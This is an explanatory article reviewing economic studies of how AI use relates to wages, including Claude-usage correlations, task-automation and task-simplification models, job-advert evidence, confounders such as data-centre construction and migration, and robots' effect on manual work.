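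They also separated conversations in which Claude did the task from those in which it helped a person do it. More conversations of the first kind were associated with 2.3 percent lower pay, and more of the second kind with 2.5 percent higher pay. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* concludes that AI's effect on incomes depends largely on whether it supports or replaces workers' tasks.

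That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The wages are from 2024, and Anthropic published its first data on Claude use in February 2025, so the study does not measure how pay changed as people began to use AI. Well-paid cognitive jobs involve more tasks that a chatbot can help with, but software developers, for example, were already well paid before people used chatbots at work. Controlling for job content removes this problem only to the extent that the O*NET scores capture the differences between jobs.

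AI use and pay can be positively correlated across occupations even while AI lowers pay. Suppose translators' pay falls from 32 to 29 dollars an hour after they start using chatbots, while roofers' pay rises from 24 to 25. The correlation is positive because translators still earn more and use more AI, but the pay gap between them and roofers has shrunk from 8 dollars an hour to 4.

Another difficulty is that exposure is measured as an occupation's share of all Claude conversations. An occupation with twice as many workers as another could therefore have twice the exposure, even if workers in both used Claude equally often. University and college teachers account for 20 percent of conversations, partly because the wage data combine 37 O*NET occupations into that one category.

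The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns call the relationship minor, but if 1 percent more exposure really went with 0.5 percent higher pay, doubling exposure would go with 41 percent higher pay. They may have meant a coefficient of 0.005, in which case doubling exposure would go with about 0.3 percent higher pay.

### When AI takes over part of a job

Wage data can't yet show the long-run effects of AI, so economists simulate them. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) start from the fact that most jobs combine several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others. Pay then rises or falls depending on how good the worker is at the remaining tasks.

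In their model, a worker's log wage is an amount common to the occupation plus the worker's average log skill, weighted by the share of time the job devotes to each task. Automating a task reduces its weight to zero and raises the other weights in proportion. The change in pay is then

change in log wage = change common to the occupation + a × (average skill in remaining tasks − skill in automated task)

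where a is the share of time that the automated task used to take. The common change covers the gain in productivity, the loss of work to machines, and changes in the price of what the occupation produces.

In an earlier version of the paper, Freund and Mann (2025) give the example of two lawyers, one best at processing documents and the other at dealing with clients. The table adds invented numbers and leaves out the change common to all lawyers.

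| | Reviewing documents | Dealing with clients | Drafting | Log wage before | Log wage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | |
| Share of time after | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | | |
| Nora's log skill | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Omar's log skill | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.20 | 4.33 |

Nora and Omar, both lawyers, initially earn about 67 dollars an hour each. After software takes over document review, Nora's pay falls to 55 dollars and Omar's rises to 76. They had the same occupation and the same exposure, so no occupation-level measure could have predicted whose pay would fall.

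To apply this to the whole labour market, Freund and Mann needed to know how good people are at each task, which no survey records. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET task statements into 38 kinds of task and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on them. They then inferred skills from the wages and job choices of 6,033 Americans between 1979 and 2018. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their engineering wage indicates how well they code. Because economists both code and write, their wage as an economist then indicates how well they write.

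In the simulation, AI automates part of each task, in proportion to the task's exposure to language models. Freund and Mann find that moderate exposure raises pay on average, because it frees people to do what they are best at. But high exposure lowers average pay, because many people in the most exposed occupations chose them because they were good at the tasks that AI takes over. The biggest gains and the biggest losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations.

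In the simulation, non-routine manual skill and social skill become more valuable, and analytical skill less so. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners because analytical skill is more common among high earners. The gains are small, averaging no more than about 3 percent at any point in the wage distribution.

The model is better suited to explaining wage differences between workers in the same occupation than the gap between manual and cognitive occupations. Differences between occupations account for 30 percent of wage variation in the data but only 13 percent in the model.

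### When AI makes tasks easier

AI can also help people do tasks that used to be too difficult for them. A clerk who writes poorly can produce a decent report with a chatbot, while a good writer gains less. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call this simplification in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. Their model also includes augmentation, in which AI makes everyone faster at a task, and automation, in which AI does the task alone.

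Each task in the model requires certain levels of manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skill, on O*NET's scale from 1 to 7. Workers who fall short in one skill are less productive, by a factor of

e^(−0.044 × shortfall²)

Squaring the shortfall makes each further step add a larger penalty than the last. The table shows what happens if AI lowers a task's requirement by one step, the most common change in the main scenario.

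| Shortfall before AI | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 84% | 25% |

People who were furthest behind in skill gain the most from AI, while those who already had enough skill gain nothing. The people who gain can now compete for jobs that used to be beyond them, which lowers the pay premium in those jobs.

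When AI makes tasks easier, workers in the model learn less, because they learn by doing tasks that are somewhat too hard for them. In the main scenario, the loss of learning outweighs the direct gain in productivity, so simplification alone lowers average wages by about 3 percent.

Althoff and Reichardt used language models to rate how AI would affect every O*NET task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, their main one, AI saves workers about a quarter of their time on average and can do 22 percent of tasks alone. It simplifies writing, judgement and time management most, and installing, maintaining and repairing equipment least.

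They estimate that average wages would eventually be 28 percent higher in that scenario, and that the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th would be 24 percent lower. A drop of that size would reduce the ratio of 5.4 that Maestas and colleagues found to about 4.1. The ratio would fall by 13 percent with slow progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

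These figures assume that everyone adopts AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and when Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs that are highest for these workers, the ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24, and the gain in average wages shrinks to just 0.3 percent. The prediction of lower inequality therefore depends much less on universal adoption than the prediction of higher pay does.

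### What the models imply for manual skill

| | Freund and Mann | Althoff and Reichardt, moderate progress |
|---|---|---|
| Average wages | Small rise | 28% rise, or 0.3% with adoption costs |
| Inequality | Slight fall | 90–10 ratio falls 24%, or 15% with adoption costs |
| Manual skill | Non-routine manual skill gains value | Loses little value |
| Verbal skill | No separate measure | Loses the most value |
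| Mathematical skill | Part of analytical skill, which loses value | Loses little value |
| Social skill | Gains value | Loses value |

Both models predict that manual skill will hold its value better than most cognitive skills. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI still benefits people with high verbal skill, but each extra point of verbal skill on the seven-point scale reduces the benefit by the equivalent of about 0.8 percent of lifetime pay. The reduction per point is smallest for manual and mathematical skill.

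In Freund and Mann's model, AI makes social skill more important by taking over information processing, which leaves people with more time for clients and colleagues. Social skill matters less in Althoff and Reichardt's model because AI also makes social tasks easier.

The results for mathematics seem fragile. In Althoff and Reichardt (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, mathematical skill was the only kind that gained value, but in the current version it loses a little.

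The predictions for average wages differ so much partly because Freund and Mann assume that AI is barely worth using and so saves almost no money, while Althoff and Reichardt assume that AI does automated tasks 27 percent more cheaply than people and also makes people faster at the rest.

Althoff and Reichardt measure manual skill with tests of mechanical comprehension and knowledge of cars and workshop tools. Freund and Mann's result is for non-routine manual skill, which they associate with skilled trades. Neither model uses "manual skill" to mean strength or stamina, so the predictions apply more to mechanics and electricians than to people who stack shelves.

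More jobs in an occupation don't necessarily mean better pay. Althoff and Reichardt predict that construction and manufacturing occupations will become more important and administrative ones will shrink. But they find that the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall most, because easier tasks let more people in. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe this as a race between productivity and scarcity, in which AI raises an occupation's pay by making its workers more productive and lowers it by making them easier to replace.

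### Hiring and pay since ChatGPT

Job adverts provide some evidence that AI has begun to simplify occupations. Althoff and Reichardt measured how often American adverts used words specific to a professional field, to gauge the expertise employers wanted. Before 2022, the frequency of these words followed the same trend in occupations that AI was likely to simplify as in others. By early 2026, it had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations more for each additional standard deviation of predicted simplification, and the decline was accelerating.

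This supports the model's mechanism, but employers can ask for less expertise without paying less. They may also have started writing adverts differently, perhaps with the help of AI.

The earlier version of the paper comes closer to measuring pay. In it, Althoff and Reichardt found that occupations the model predicted would benefit from AI increased their share of total wages after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By mid-2025, about 8 percent of the predicted long-run effect had appeared. But an occupation's total wages are its number of workers times their average pay, so its share can grow through hiring, without raises.

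Online freelance work has changed faster, perhaps because clients can stop buying it at once. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that job postings fell in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. The number of freelancers fell less, so more people bid for each job. Its literature review cites Hui and colleagues, who found that exposed freelancers got fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT's release, with larger losses among the top-rated. It also cites a 2025 comparison in which postings for work that AI could automate fell relative to postings for manual-intensive work. But "manual" jobs on a freelance website are still done online, so the comparison is weak evidence about plumbers or roofers.

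Construction and extraction workers earned 27 percent more on average than office and administrative staff in the official figures for May 2025. But one year's figures can't show whether AI widened that difference.

### Other reasons trades could gain on office work

Electricians' pay could rise faster than clerks' pay even if AI has not made clerks' work less valuable. Data-centre construction raises demand for electricians, lower migration can make building workers scarcer, and the business cycle affects construction and office work at different times.

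Comparing places can help separate these causes. Suppose electricians' pay rises by 7 percent in a year and clerks' pay by 2 percent, a difference of 5 percentage points. If electricians' pay rises by only 4 percent in areas with no data-centre construction, while clerks' pay still rises by 2 percent, construction seems to account for 3 of the 5 points. The true figure could be higher, because some electricians will leave those areas to work on data centres, which raises electricians' pay there.

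The effect of data-centre construction on manual pay could be counted as an effect of AI, since data centres are partly a result of AI. But it works through spending on buildings and would fade if construction slowed, unlike the effect of a lasting fall in the value of clerical skill.

To test whether migration explains a rise in manual pay, a researcher could compare manual occupations that employ many migrants with ones that employ few but are equally unexposed to AI. If pay rises only in the occupations with many migrants, a shortage of migrant workers is a more likely cause than AI.

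The business cycle is harder to rule out. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies cut back their hiring soon afterwards. Althoff and Reichardt's analysis of job adverts controls for changes that affected every occupation equally, but not for a slump that hit software companies harder than hospitals. Comparing how occupations exposed to AI fared in earlier downturns would help to separate the two effects.

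As with earlier automation, office workers displaced by AI may also move into manual jobs and hold down pay there. The pay gap between clerks and electricians would then understate how much AI had lowered pay in both occupations.

### Robots and manual tasks

Measures of exposure to language models leave out most of what robots could do. Bouquet and Sheffi count a task as unexposed if a language model can't save much time on it, even if a machine that lifts boxes or drives a lorry could take it over. Records of chatbot use have the same gap, because a lorry driver could lose work to self-driving lorries without anyone using a chatbot. In 2023, researchers at the Pew Research Center judged that AI would greatly affect the operation of vehicles and equipment, yet Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found no Claude conversations about it.

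The 2025 version of Freund and Mann's paper compares language models with industrial robots. Workers differ more in their skill at the tasks exposed to language models than at those exposed to robots. Robots therefore have less effect on who is suited to a job, and an occupation's average wage is a better guide to how its existing workers fare under robots than under language models.

The formula for lawyers also works for manual jobs. Suppose roofers spend half their time carrying materials and half fitting tiles. Vic has a log skill of 3.4 at carrying and 3.0 at fitting, while Wes has the reverse, so both start with a log wage of 3.2. If a robot takes over the carrying, Vic's log wage falls to 3.0 and Wes's rises to 3.4, again leaving aside any change common to all roofers. If a robot takes over the fitting instead, Vic's rises to 3.4 and Wes's falls to 3.0. If robots can do both tasks,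 neither man has any roofing work left.

Better robots could also undo the advantage that both models predict for manual skill. Althoff and Reichardt's result depends on AI simplifying repair and installation less than it simplifies writing. If a machine could guide a beginner through rewiring a house, or do the rewiring itself, an experienced electrician's skill would lose value for the same reason that verbal skill does in their model.
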